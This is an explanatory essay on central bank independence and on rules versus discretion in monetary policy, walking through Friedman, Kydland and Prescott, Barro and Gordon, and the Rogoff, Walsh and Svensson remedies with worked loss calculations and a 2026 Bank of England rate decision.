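# Rules, discretion and independent central banks as democratic self-binding, and what delegation to AI would inherit

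## What central banks decide, and what it means to make them independent

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets a short-term interest rate that other interest rates tend to follow. The Federal Reserve does this in the United States, the European Central Bank in the euro area and the Bank of England in the United Kingdom. In most countries the decision belongs to a committee of unelected officials, who serve long, fixed terms and decide separately from the government of the day. This arrangement is called central bank independence. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, reports that at least 78 national constitutions refer to the status of the central bank.

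Democracies treat few decisions this way. Interest rates affect nearly every household, and voters can normally dismiss the people who make decisions this important. The main economic defence of the arrangement is that a government free to set interest rates as it likes will tend to produce more inflation without creating extra jobs. That defence depends on how interest rates affect spending and how people's expectations about prices affect employment.

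### What the interest rate does

In the United Kingdom this rate is called Bank Rate. The Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026) defines it as the rate the Bank pays commercial banks on the money they hold with it and charges them on any loans it makes to them. When Bank Rate goes up, commercial banks usually charge more for mortgages and business loans and offer savers more. Households with larger loan payments have less to spend on other things, and saving earns more. Weaker demand makes it harder for firms to raise prices, so inflation slows. A cut in Bank Rate has the opposite effects. The central bank's influence is indirect because commercial banks create most of the money in circulation when they grant loans. The central bank changes the terms on which they lend but does not usually lend to households or ordinary firms itself.

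The Bank of England's decision of 5 November 2026 is a typical example of what central banks decide. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. UK inflation stood at 3.5 per cent in September, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027, against a target of 2 per cent. Its Monetary Policy Committee voted by eight to one to raise Bank Rate from 3.75 to 4 per cent. The one dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted 4.25 per cent (Anews, *Bank of England raises interest rate to 4%*, 2026). Raising the rate would not produce more oil or gas, but the committee was worried that firms would pass higher costs into prices and that workers would then ask for higher pay to keep up. It had seen little sign of either so far, but it raised the rate because it expected both.

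### Expected inflation and the natural rate

Employers and workers agree wages in advance, so every wage bargain depends on a guess about inflation. Suppose both sides expect prices to rise by 2 per cent and settle on a pay rise of 3 per cent. If prices then rise by 5 per cent, the worker's pay buys about 2 per cent less than before, instead of the 1 per cent more that both sides expected. The employer sells at higher prices but still pays the agreed wage, so hiring becomes more profitable, firms take on more workers and output grows. At the next bargain, workers ask for a rise that allows for 5 per cent inflation, and the reason for the extra hiring disappears.

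The classic statement of this point is Milton Friedman's presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967, published as *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968). Friedman imagined a central bank that tries to hold unemployment at 3 per cent when the economy cannot sustain so low a rate. The bank makes money grow faster, and people spend more. Firms raise output, and the unemployed take jobs at wages that look good by the old price level. Then workers notice that prices have risen and demand higher wages, and unemployment climbs back towards its old level even though money is still growing at the faster rate. To keep unemployment at 3 per cent, the bank would have to keep raising the rate of money growth. In Friedman's words, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not."

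The same mechanism works in reverse, so unemployment can rise even when inflation is very high, if it is lower than people expected. Friedman's example was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year. When the government cut inflation to about 45 per cent, unemployment jumped because wages were still rising at a pace that suited the old expectation.

Friedman called the level of unemployment that prevails when inflation is what people expected the *natural rate*, and economists use the term for output in the same sense. Conversable Economist's *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018) describes the label as potentially confusing. The natural rate is not inherently desirable, and it is not fixed. Friedman thought that minimum wages and strong unions raised it and that better information about vacancies would lower it,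 so a legislature can move it. A central bank cannot do so by issuing money, except temporarily. The bank also cannot simply aim for the natural rate, because the rate shifts and Friedman knew of no accurate way to estimate it.

Later events favoured this theory. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, recounts that American inflation rose in the years after the address, and that inflation and unemployment then rose together. That should not have happened if higher inflation permanently lowered unemployment. Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so the decade is not a clean test, but it helped persuade economists. Robert Hall and Thomas Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, describe how economists first thought that expected inflation fed only partly into actual inflation, but later agreed with Friedman that it fed in fully. Bruegel's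 *Milton Friedman's "The role of monetary policy"* summarises Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, who say the weak growth after 2009 may still lead economists to re-examine the natural rate, although they think a slowdown in productivity is the simplest explanation.

Friedman's personal judgment was that the first effects of unexpected inflation, including the temporary gain in jobs, last two to five years, which is roughly the life of a parliament. A government could therefore enjoy the boom before an election and leave the inflation for afterwards. Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, said in a 2017 lecture, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, that this temptation was one of the main motives for taking control of interest rates away from politicians.

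### Rules, discretion and Friedman's case for a fixed rule

Under *discretion*, a policymaker chooses what looks best at each moment and makes no binding promise about later choices. The Bank of England's decision in November 2026 was discretionary. Andrew Bailey, the governor, said that the committee "will judge the outlook at each meeting". He thought a further increase likely unless the conflict ended, but did not commit to one.

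Under a *rule*, the policymaker commits to a policy in advance. Friedman wanted the central bank to announce a steady growth rate for the money supply, between 3 and 5 per cent a year, and keep to it in good times and bad. Rules can also be conditional. In *Rules vs. Discretion*, Buol and Vaughan (2003) call any plan a rule if it specifies in advance how policy will respond to each set of circumstances. The best-known example is the economist John Taylor's formula, which sets the interest rate based on inflation and the gap between actual and sustainable output. A bank that follows this formula may change its interest rate often, but it has given up the freedom to reconsider how it responds.

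Friedman defended his rule by arguing that officials know too little about the timing and size of their own effects to smooth out every small disturbance, and will add new ones if they try. A change in monetary policy, he argued, affects the economy only six to fifteen months later, but officials respond to today's conditions. When they see that their first step has done nothing yet, they take a stronger one, and by the time the effects arrive they are too large. By his account, the Federal Reserve tightened at least a year late in 1966 and then tightened too much; at the end of the year it rightly reversed course, but again went too far. He listed similar episodes going back to 1919, the worst of them between 1929 and 1933, when the Federal Reserve let the American money stock fall by a third.

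This explains two otherwise odd features of the rule. Friedman agreed that the price level mattered more in its own right than the quantity of money, but he wanted the central bank to target money because its actions affected prices less directly and less predictably than they affected money. He also cared more about keeping money growth steady than about the exact rate. He would have preferred a constant rate that produced mild inflation or deflation to a better average rate with wide swings around it.

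Central banks that steered by the quantity of money found that it no longer gave them adequate control of inflation. Debelle quotes Gerald Bouey, a governor of the Bank of Canada: "We didn't abandon monetary targets, they abandoned us." Stanley Fischer, in *Rules versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, also identifies a gap in the argument for the rule. If steady money growth is the best policy, a central bank with full discretion can choose it every year and remain free to depart from it in an emergency. Officials' ignorance is a reason for caution, but it is a reason to bind the bank to a rule only if they persistently overrate what they know. Friedman's list of episodes gives some support to the view that they do, but better forecasting would weaken the case. A stronger argument for binding the policymaker came in 1977, when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that discretion can fail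 even when officials are well informed and public-spirited. The reason is what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today stops being best once others have acted on it.

### Freedom over ends and freedom over means

Independence becomes an issue when a central bank has to exercise judgment rather than follow a fixed rule. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1994 conference paper, that a bank ordered to deliver a given growth rate of money would be a technical office with no real say over its purpose or methods. They distinguish two kinds of independence. A bank with *goal independence* sets its own objective, and could decide, for instance, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with *instrument independence* chooses the means, such as the interest rate, to pursue an objective that others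 have set.

The Bank of England has instrument independence only. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires it to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, defines price stability by letter. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, confirmed the definition as consumer price inflation of 2 per cent a year. The committee of November 2026 could set Bank Rate at 3.75, 4 or 4.25 per cent, but it could not raise the inflation target to 5 per cent.

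The Federal Reserve also has considerable goal independence. Its statute names maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but gives no guidance on what to do when these conflict. Congress attached no number to "stable prices", so the Federal Reserve chose 2 per cent itself and made it a formal target in January 2012 (Plosser 2016, *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*). This freedom has limits, since Congress can change the statute. Like the Federal Reserve, most central banks set their own target, van 't Klooster finds, and among the major ones only the Bank of England receives its figure from the finance ministry.

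Debelle and Fischer preferred the division Britain later adopted, in which politicians set the goal and the bank decides how to pursue it and answers for the result. They thought that a country must choose between longer, deeper recessions and more variable inflation, and that a bank cut off from politics should not make that choice alone. Debelle still held this view in 2017.

### How independence spread

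Reformers had the example of the German Bundesbank, which enjoyed wide freedom from the government and had kept inflation low for some forty years. In 1989 New Zealand gave its Reserve Bank significant independence and made the governor directly accountable for any failure to achieve price stability. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 provided for a highly independent European Central Bank and required the national central banks that joined the system to meet a prescribed standard of independence. By 1994 Chile, France, Mexico and Venezuela had also given their central banks more independence, while the Bank of England still took orders from the Treasury. The British government handed the interest-rate decision to the Bank in 1997, and the Act making this law took effect on 1 June 1998. Many of the same countries adopted numerical inflation targets in these years, and Britain did so before it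 made its central bank independent.

### The question

The rise in Bank Rate in November 2026 made borrowing more expensive for businesses and many homeowners, although the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had sought to ease the cost of living, as The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* (2026) reports. No minister had a vote on the rise. Parliament could repeal the 1998 Act, so the public has not permanently lost control of the decision, and Plosser, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks that no democracy can bind itself completely. But the arrangement depends on the fact that repeal takes time and does a government some political damage. When a public gives up easy control of a decision, what does it gain, what does it lose, and who is entitled to make that choice?

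The usual argument for independence, given in Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), is that keeping inflation low takes a credible commitment to steps that will at times be highly unpopular, and an independent bank can make that commitment. It is easy to understate what the public gives up in return. A change in interest rates moves income between savers and borrowers and affects who has a job. Debelle, a central banker himself, grants that monetary policy has always had such effects. Voters who want a different balance this year have no quick way to get it. Many people with mortgages in 2026 also had no vote in the 1997 election that chose the Parliament behind the 1998 Act, because they were children or not yet born.

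## Showing that there is a commitment problem to solve

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, assumed away the difficulties that worried Friedman. In their model, officials know how strongly and how quickly policy works, society agrees on its goals, and the officials share those goals. These officials can still do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by keeping to a plan, because the public acts first, based on what it expects them to do later.

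### Houses on a flood plain

Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses in a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If buyers were sure that the government would never build the levees, they would stay away, and the government would never face the choice. But buyers can predict that the government will protect their houses, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers follows with the levees. The government could prevent this with a law against building on the plain, but not by announcing that it won't build levees, because everyone can see that it will want to go back on its word.

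Kydland and Prescott state the general case with two periods. In the first period, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period comes, a government with discretion takes those actions as given and picks the best policy from there on. A government that planned both periods at the outset would also consider how its later policy affects what people do earlier. Considering this effect makes no difference if people's early actions do not depend on later policy, or if those actions do not matter to society, either directly or through what people do afterwards. On the flood plain it makes a large difference, because people build houses there when they expect levees, and the houses are costly to protect.

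Patents have the same structure. Once an inventor has made a discovery, society would gain by letting everyone use it, but few people would propose cancelling patents on that ground, because future inventors would have less reason to invent. Taxes on capital are a harder case. Chari's *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) models an economy in which people decide how much to save before the government sets its taxes. The government then has a good reason to tax savings heavily, because the tax cannot discourage saving that has already happened, whereas a tax on wages makes people work less. Savers foresee this and save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on wages.

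Surprisingly, even a government that wants only what its citizens want can face this commitment problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, traces the result to an external effect, meaning that each person's choice affects others in ways that person has no reason to consider. Someone who builds on the flood plain pays for the house but only a small share of the levee, and staying away saves the taxpayer nothing if the neighbours build anyway.

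The commitment problem arises even when officials weigh the whole future each time they decide, as they do in Kydland and Prescott's model. Today's officials have no way to make their successors care about how future policy affects what people do today. Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion does not assume that policymakers are short-sighted or, in their words, "stupid or evil".

Officials may not be able to solve this problem by trial and error. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used a tax credit to steady business investment. It estimated how firms responded, chose the best credit based on that estimate, found that firms behaved differently under the new policy, and estimated again. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was decidedly worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the process did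 not settle, and the swings grew with each round. The economies were invented, though with plausible numbers, so the simulations show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

### Why discretion raises inflation without creating jobs

In the inflation example, wage bargains play the part of the houses. Kydland and Prescott write unemployment as

u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π)

where u is unemployment, u* the natural rate, π actual inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected. The positive number λ tells how strongly a surprise affects jobs. As in Friedman's account, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Officials dislike both inflation and unemployment, and would like unemployment to be lower than the natural rate.

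Suppose that employers and workers expect no inflation and fix wages accordingly. The officials can then put people to work by creating half a per cent of inflation, which does hardly any harm, so they do. But employers and workers understand the officials' position, so they would not have expected zero in the first place. If they expect 1 per cent, the officials may still want to go to 1.5. The temptation ends only at a rate so high that the harm from a further surprise would outweigh the benefit of the extra jobs. People expect that rate and get it, and unemployment stays at the natural rate, where it would have been with stable prices. Economists call the extra inflation the *inflation bias*.

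The argument depends on the public's ability to predict policy. If people simply projected past inflation forward, officials could plan around those forecasts using ordinary methods. Kydland and Prescott assumed instead that forecasts are right on average. They conceded that economists still disputed this assumption, but argued that the problem arises even if policy is only partly predictable.

### When a reputation can hold a promise

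A central bank sets policy over and over, so if it breaks one promise, people may not believe the next. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much protection this gives. They wrote the cost to society in each period as

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, in extra jobs or government revenue. The weights a and b set how much each matters. If a = 2 and b = 4, then z = π² − 4(π − πᵉ), with inflation in per cent and the loss z in arbitrary units.

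Officials with discretion treat expected inflation as given. When inflation is π per cent, a little more adds harm at the rate 2π and benefit at the rate 4, so they choose 2 per cent. The public works this out and expects 2 per cent, which removes the surprise and its benefit and leaves a net harm of 4. If the officials could bind themselves to zero inflation, people would expect zero and there would be no net harm. If people expected zero and the officials then chose 2 per cent, the harm would be 4 and the benefit 8, for a net benefit of 4.

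| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| Promise of zero, kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promise of zero, believed and broken | 0% | 2% | −4 |

Breaking the promise gives the best result in the table, and the public benefits too, because the officials in Barro and Gordon's model want what the public wants. So nobody can rely on the promise unless something backs it.

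Now suppose that after a broken promise people expect 2 per cent inflation for one period and then trust the officials again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation improves the result by 4 today and worsens it by 4 in the next period. The officials multiply the next period's loss by a discount factor q, which is below 1 because they care less about later losses. If q is 0.9, they count the loss as 3.6, which is less than the gain of 4. The public knows that they would therefore break the promise.

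A less ambitious promise is easier to keep. If the officials promise inflation of p per cent, breaking the promise gains them (2 − p)² and costs them q(4 − p²). At p = 1 the gain is 1 and the loss 2.7, so people can believe a promise of 1 per cent. The lowest promise they can believe is the one at which gain and loss are equal:

p = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q at 0.9, inflation is about 0.1 per cent. It rises to about 0.7 per cent with q at 0.5, and returns to 2 per cent if officials care nothing about the future. Patient officials can therefore get most of the benefit of a binding rule through reputation alone. Barro and Gordon expected higher inflation in wartime because governments then discount the future more heavily and need revenue more urgently.

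The figure of 0.1 per cent also depends on how long the public stays suspicious. If people withheld their trust for two periods instead of one, the loss from breaking a promise of zero inflation would be 4 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 6.84, and even that promise would hold. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to tell which length of punishment would prevail.

Officials can keep a promise about inflation without producing the same rate every year. Let b, the benefit from each point of surprise inflation, average 4, and suppose that officials learn its value for the year after the public has formed its expectations. In Barro and Gordon's model, the ideal rule then sets inflation at (b − 4)/2. That gives 1 per cent in an emergency that raises b to 6, and −1 per cent in a quiet year when b is 2. People expect zero inflation because the surprises average out to zero. The rule is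 hardest to follow in quiet years, when officials must let prices fall and accept some lost jobs even though zero inflation would look better to everyone at the time. If they refuse, people come to expect inflation on average, and officials have less to gain from a surprise when they most need one.

Barro and Gordon had already called reputation a "fragile approximation" to an enforced rule in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981). If everyone knows when the officials' last period will be, the officials will break their promise in that period, so they have no reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start. Officials can also blame inflation on events, or declare that a bad old regime has ended and ask for a fresh start. In Stokey's analysis, people can easily check a promise about the exchange rate, but if they cannot observe money growth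 directly, they have to judge the bank by inflation, which also moves for other reasons, and they will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word. Chari adds that reputation works in these models only if a small breach abruptly changes what people believe, and that a government has little past evidence for predicting such a change.

### Whether central bankers yield to the temptation

Officials are tempted to create jobs by surprise only if they want unemployment below the natural rate. Barro and Gordon thought officials had reason to want this, because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society. Even a public-spirited official would therefore welcome more employment than the natural rate allows.

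Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, describes a different attitude in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't* (2019). He says the Federal Reserve reads its legal goal of "maximum employment" as bringing unemployment down to its natural rate. An official with that aim has no reason to create surprise inflation once unemployment reaches that rate. Blinder was blunter in an earlier book of lectures, where he wrote that academics had worked on "either the wrong problem or a nonproblem" (quoted in Danny Reviews' *Central Banking*).

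Bennett McCallum reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), and repeated it in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He thinks a central bank without binding commitments need not produce an inflation bias. A bank can set its average rate of money creation independently of how strongly it responds to booms and recessions, so it can fight recessions and still keep average inflation low. On this view, a bank that understands Kydland and Prescott's argument can choose not to pursue the extra jobs.

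Barro and Gordon anticipated part of this in a footnote to their 1981 paper, where they noted that the inflation bias disappears if the policymaker regards the natural rate of unemployment as the right one. They suggested that society could get the benefits of a rule by giving the decision to an agent whose preferences differ from its own. On this reading, Blinder's Federal Reserve is an example of successful delegation, and its conduct is poor evidence of what a finance minister would do with the same powers.

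Barro and Gordon reply to the idea that officials can simply decline to create surprise inflation by arguing that declining is not the best choice at the moment of decision. Wages are already fixed by then, and a surprise would do good by the public's own standards. They wrote that recommending stable prices to officials in that position is like advising firms to produce more with the same inputs. But real central bankers decide many times, and in a later example by Barro and Gordon, a patient bank can hold inflation close to zero without any formal commitment. Much of the disagreement with McCallum therefore depends on how patient officials are and how long the public remembers a broken promise, and the models take both as given.

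The best-known American disinflation offers evidence for both sides. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, when inflation was very high, and announced that the bank would slow the growth of money whatever happened to interest rates. He later wrote that this had imposed a discipline the bank had lacked, and that the bank was "lashed to the mast". So a determined opponent of inflation thought it useful to tie his own hands, but he did so under the discretion he already had. In 1982, with inflation coming down, he dropped the policy, and in Blinder's account the Federal Reserve kept its credibility.

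*Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* objects that reformers used Kydland and Prescott's 1977 argument against discretion to give central bankers as much discretion as possible, with little thought for the risks. The criticism is fair as far as the theory goes, because an independent bank that chooses its policy afresh at every meeting is not following a rule. The 1977 argument favours such a bank only if it is less tempted than the government or has a better reputation to lose.

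### Other causes of high inflation

A country can have high inflation without having Kydland and Prescott's problem, and a remedy that suits one cause may do nothing for another.

One cause is the electoral calendar. A government that wants a boom before polling day serves itself at the public's expense, whereas the officials in Kydland and Prescott's model would be tempted to surprise the public for its own good even if they never faced a vote. Giving the decision to people whose jobs do not depend on the election would weaken the electoral motive without requiring them to promise anything about future policy, but it would not remove the temptation to surprise the public for its own good.

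Government debt creates a separate temptation to cause unexpected inflation, which reduces the real value of what the government owes. The American public debt was around 1 trillion dollars in 1981, and Barro and Gordon estimated that each 1 per cent of surprise inflation reduced its real value by about 10 billion dollars, roughly as much as the Federal Reserve earned from creating money in a year. This is a true case of time inconsistency. Once lenders have bought bonds, they are in the same position as Chari's savers, so they demand higher interest in advance. Blinder's objection does not apply here, because the temptation does not depend on anyone wanting unemployment below the natural rate. The government can remove the gain from a surprise by issuing bonds whose payments rise with prices. But Barro and Gordon noted that if such bonds make inflation less painful, officials have less reason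 to avoid it.

Impatience is easy to confuse with the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott describe. An impatient person may resolve to start saving next year and then, when next year comes, prefer to spend because their preferences have shifted. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, as Chari points out, nobody's preferences change, and the problem arises because there is more than one decision-maker. Someone alone on an island could be impatient but could not have the problem of the flood plain, because nobody else would be there to anticipate the decision. A waiting period helps against impatience by separating the decision from the moment of temptation, and the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggest before new policy rules take effect would also do this.

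The two problems can make each other worse. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, gives the policymaker in Barro and Gordon's model a bias towards the present, and finds that this narrows the range of inflation targets that reputation can enforce. In the example above, if impatience reduced the weight on the next period from 0.9 to 0.6, the lowest promised inflation rate that people could believe would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

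Officials can also be wrong or unlucky. A bank that aims honestly at the natural rate has to estimate it, and if its estimate is too low, it will create inflation without being tempted to, so it needs better economics. Christina and David Romer observe in *Institutions for Monetary Stability* that earlier studies of how to design monetary institutions presume time inconsistency is the central problem. The Romers want arrangements that bring new economic understanding quickly into decisions. Blinder points to another source of inflation, the oil shocks of the 1970s. The price of oil rose relative to other goods, and because the prices of those other goods would not fall, some inflation was bound to follow. Stokey suspects that incompetence and pressure from special interests explain many of the biggest policy blunders better than time inconsistency does.

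She also argues that rules that are hard to change give some protection against greedy, short-sighted or misguided governments. This makes the diagnosis harder to test, because a rule might lower inflation by restraining any of these kinds of government. A fall in inflation after a reform is therefore weak evidence that Kydland and Prescott identified the cause.

### Conditions for applying the argument

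A decision has to meet five conditions before Kydland and Prescott's argument supports taking it away from whoever now makes it.

1. People act now on what they expect the decision-maker to do later. An engineer deciding how high to build a dam does not have to worry that the river is guessing, but a government deciding whether to build one has to think about the people who might buy houses below it.

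2. Those early actions affect the public as a whole. If a bad guess harms only the person who makes it, the decision-maker has no reason to steer what people expect.

3. Once people have acted, the decision-maker can serve its own goals better by departing from the plan. For interest rates this is the condition in dispute. Blinder's evidence counts against it where the motive is to create jobs. The case is stronger for a finance ministry with large debts in its own currency.

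4. People can see the departure coming, at least in part. If they cannot, the decision-maker can go on surprising them, and the public's complaint is about deception.

5. Reputation is too weak to hold the promise. Where officials are patient, expect to stay in the game and act in plain view, a formal commitment may add very little. In Barro and Gordon's example with q at 0.9, it would lower inflation by about 0.1 of a percentage point, and the public would have to decide whether that was worth the control it gave up.

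## Choosing a remedy: fixed rule, conservative banker, contract or target

A government that cannot rely on reputation has other ways to make its promise of low inflation believable. It can write a fixed rule into law, hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than it does, penalise the central banker for inflation, or set the bank a target. These remedies differ mainly in how much freedom to fight recessions a country gives up for low average inflation.

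### An economy with shocks

To compare them, we need a model in which the central bank has something useful to do. Let society's loss in a given year be

π² + λ(y − k)²

where π is inflation, y is output in per cent above its natural rate, and k is the output that society would like. The weight on output relative to inflation is λ, a letter that Kydland and Prescott used for something else. Output depends on surprise inflation and on luck:

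y = π − πᵉ + ε

The shock ε is negative when oil becomes scarce, for example, and positive after a good harvest. Employers and workers set wages before they know the shock. The policymaker chooses inflation after seeing it, so monetary policy can reduce the effect of a shock that wage agreements could not take into account.

In this example, λ = 1, k = 2, and ε is either +2 or −2 with equal probability, so its variance is 4. These values are arbitrary but keep the arithmetic short. *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) derives the losses from discretion and from two kinds of rule in a model of this form.

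### Discretion against a fixed rule

A policymaker with discretion takes expected inflation and the shock as given. A little more inflation does harm at the rate 2π and, by raising output, does good at the rate 2(2 − y). The policymaker therefore stops where π = 2 − y, which works out as

π = (πᵉ + 2 − ε)/2

Since the shock averages zero, average inflation is (πᵉ + 2)/2, and the only expectation that is right on average is 2 per cent. In a bad year, inflation is then 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below its natural rate. In a good year, inflation is 1 per cent and output is 1 per cent above its natural rate. The loss is 9 + 9 = 18 in the bad year and 1 + 1 = 2 in the good year, so the expected loss is 10.

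Now suppose the law fixes inflation at zero whatever happens. People expect zero inflation, and each shock affects output in full. In a bad year, output is 4 points short of what society wants, and the loss is 16. In a good year, the shock raises output to exactly the 2 per cent that society wants, and the loss is zero. The expected loss is 8, so the fixed rule beats discretion.

That ranking depends on the size of the shocks. If their variance is V, the loss is 8 + V/2 under discretion and 4 + V under the fixed rule. Without shocks, discretion has the larger loss because of its inflation bias, but its loss rises only half as fast with V because the policymaker offsets part of every shock. Both losses equal 12 at a variance of 8. Above that, the fixed rule is worse than no remedy. At a variance of 16, its loss is 20, compared with 16 under discretion.

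Friedman's rule has a further weakness, because it fixes the growth of money and so controls inflation only indirectly. Flood and Isard add a second disturbance, which makes inflation diverge from money growth. In their model, a policymaker with discretion sees this disturbance and offsets it, but a bank with a fixed money rule cannot. Even a variance of 1 in this disturbance raises the expected loss under the money rule from 8 to 10, which eliminates the rule's advantage over discretion. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, thinks that writing Friedman's rule into the American constitution would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how much changes in payment systems would destabilise the demand for money.

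### The best rule and why nobody can simply adopt it

The ideal policymaker would respond to shocks as the discretionary one does but would not try to push output above its natural rate. This means setting inflation at −ε/2, or 1 per cent in a bad year and −1 per cent in a good one. Inflation averages zero, so people expect zero. The loss is 10 in a bad year and 2 in a good one, and the expected loss is 6.

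The shocks account for 2 of that 6. The other 4 arises because output averages its natural rate and society wants it 2 per cent higher, which no monetary arrangement can deliver.

Announcing this rule is not enough, because once people expect zero inflation, the bank can cut the expected loss from 6 to 4 by adding one percentage point to whatever the rule prescribes. The rule therefore needs enforcement, and Flood and Isard point out that a complicated rule is hard to enforce. The public would have to check the bank's conduct against a long list of circumstances while economists were still revising their estimates of how the economy works. Some events are also too rare for anyone to have written the right response in advance. After the October 1987 stock market crash, there was broad agreement that central banks should supply plenty of cash, but nobody could say with much confidence how much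 to leave in the system once prices had steadied.

Canetg (2021) gives a more ordinary reason for doubting full commitment. Committees set most monetary policy, and their members serve limited terms, so later members can overturn what earlier ones promised.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed changing the person and leaving the discretion alone. Suppose the government appoints a central banker who agrees with society about everything except the weight on output. Call the banker's weight w. The banker chooses inflation afresh every year, just as the government would have done, and the same steps as before give

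π = 2w − wε/(1 + w)

Average inflation is 2w, so a banker who cares half as much about output as society does produces half the inflation bias. But this banker also does less about shocks. Society's expected loss, judged by its own weights, is

4 + 4w² + 4(1 + w²)/(1 + w)²

The first term is the 4 that nobody can remove, the second comes from average inflation, and the third from shocks. At w = 1 the total is 10, as under discretion. At w = 0 the banker cares only about inflation and holds it at zero, so the loss is 8, as under the fixed rule. Some weights in between give a lower loss than either end. The loss is about 7.4 at w = 0.1, about 6.9 at w = 0.3, which is close to the best weight, and about 7.2 at w = 0.5.

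The best banker is conservative but not fanatical. A banker who shares society's weights exactly (w = 1) already responds to shocks in the best way, so a small change in that response does almost no harm. Lowering w from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.76 in average inflation and adds less than 0.01 to the loss from shocks. Near w = 0, average inflation is already close to zero, so a slightly softer banker adds very little to it but handles shocks noticeably better. Rogoff proved the general result that the ideal agent puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

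A central banker chosen to suit calm years will be too strict when shocks are larger. If the variance of the shocks rises to 16, the best weight rises to about 0.53. A government that appoints a banker for a long term therefore has to guess how large the shocks will be.

Debelle and Fischer found another drawback of strictness, which would exist even without shocks. In their model, the government finances part of its spending from the money the central bank issues. A stricter bank issues less, so the government raises taxes that discourage production, and output falls. They conclude that a bank that delivers zero inflation may leave society worse off. Robert Hall, who commented on their paper, objected that steady and fully expected inflation raises output in this model, contrary to Friedman's natural rate hypothesis. The objection is serious, although Friedman's argument did not deal with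 a government choosing between printing money and taxing work.

### Walsh's contract and Svensson's target

Rogoff's banker accepts a worse response to shocks in order to lower average inflation. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that this sacrifice is unnecessary if the government can tie the banker's rewards to inflation. Appoint someone with society's own preferences, and take away 4 units of reward for every percentage point of inflation. The banker now minimises

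π² + (y − 2)² + 4π

Under discretion, the temptation to raise output by surprise was equally strong in good years and bad, so it added 2 points to inflation in both. A constant penalty per point of inflation therefore cancels the temptation exactly. The banker still has the same reason to treat bad years differently from good ones and sets inflation at −ε/2, and the expected loss falls to 6. The contract also pays the banker 4 units for each point by which prices fall. Since inflation averages zero, payments and penalties cancel over time.

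Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached the same result without any payments. The government sets the bank's inflation target below the rate that is best for society by the amount of the inflation bias, which here gives a target of −2 per cent. The bank then minimises (π + 2)² + (y − 2)². The first bracket expands to π² + 4π + 4, which is Walsh's contract plus a constant that affects no decision. Because the bank also wants output above the natural rate, it lets inflation rise above its target, and average inflation is zero. If the best rate were 2 per cent, the target would be zero.

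An even simpler way to reach 6 is to have an agent that weighs inflation and output as society does but aims only for the natural rate, as Blinder says the Federal Reserve does. The agent minimises π² + y², has no reason to surprise anyone, and again sets inflation at −ε/2.

In the table, a bad year is one with a shock of −2. The last column gives the expected loss if the diagnosis was wrong and society never wanted output above the natural rate.

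| Arrangement | Average inflation | Inflation in a bad year | Output in a bad year | Expected loss | Expected loss if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | 3% | −1% | 10 | 2 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | −2% | 8 | 4 |
| Rogoff's banker (w = 0.3) | 0.6% | 1.1% | −1.5% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Walsh's contract (penalty of 4) | 0% | 1% | −1% | 6 | 6 |
| Svensson's target (−2%) | 0% | 1% | −1% | 6 | 6 |
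| Agent aiming at the natural rate | 0% | 1% | −1% | 6 | 2 |
| Full commitment | 0% | 1% | −1% | 6 | 2 |

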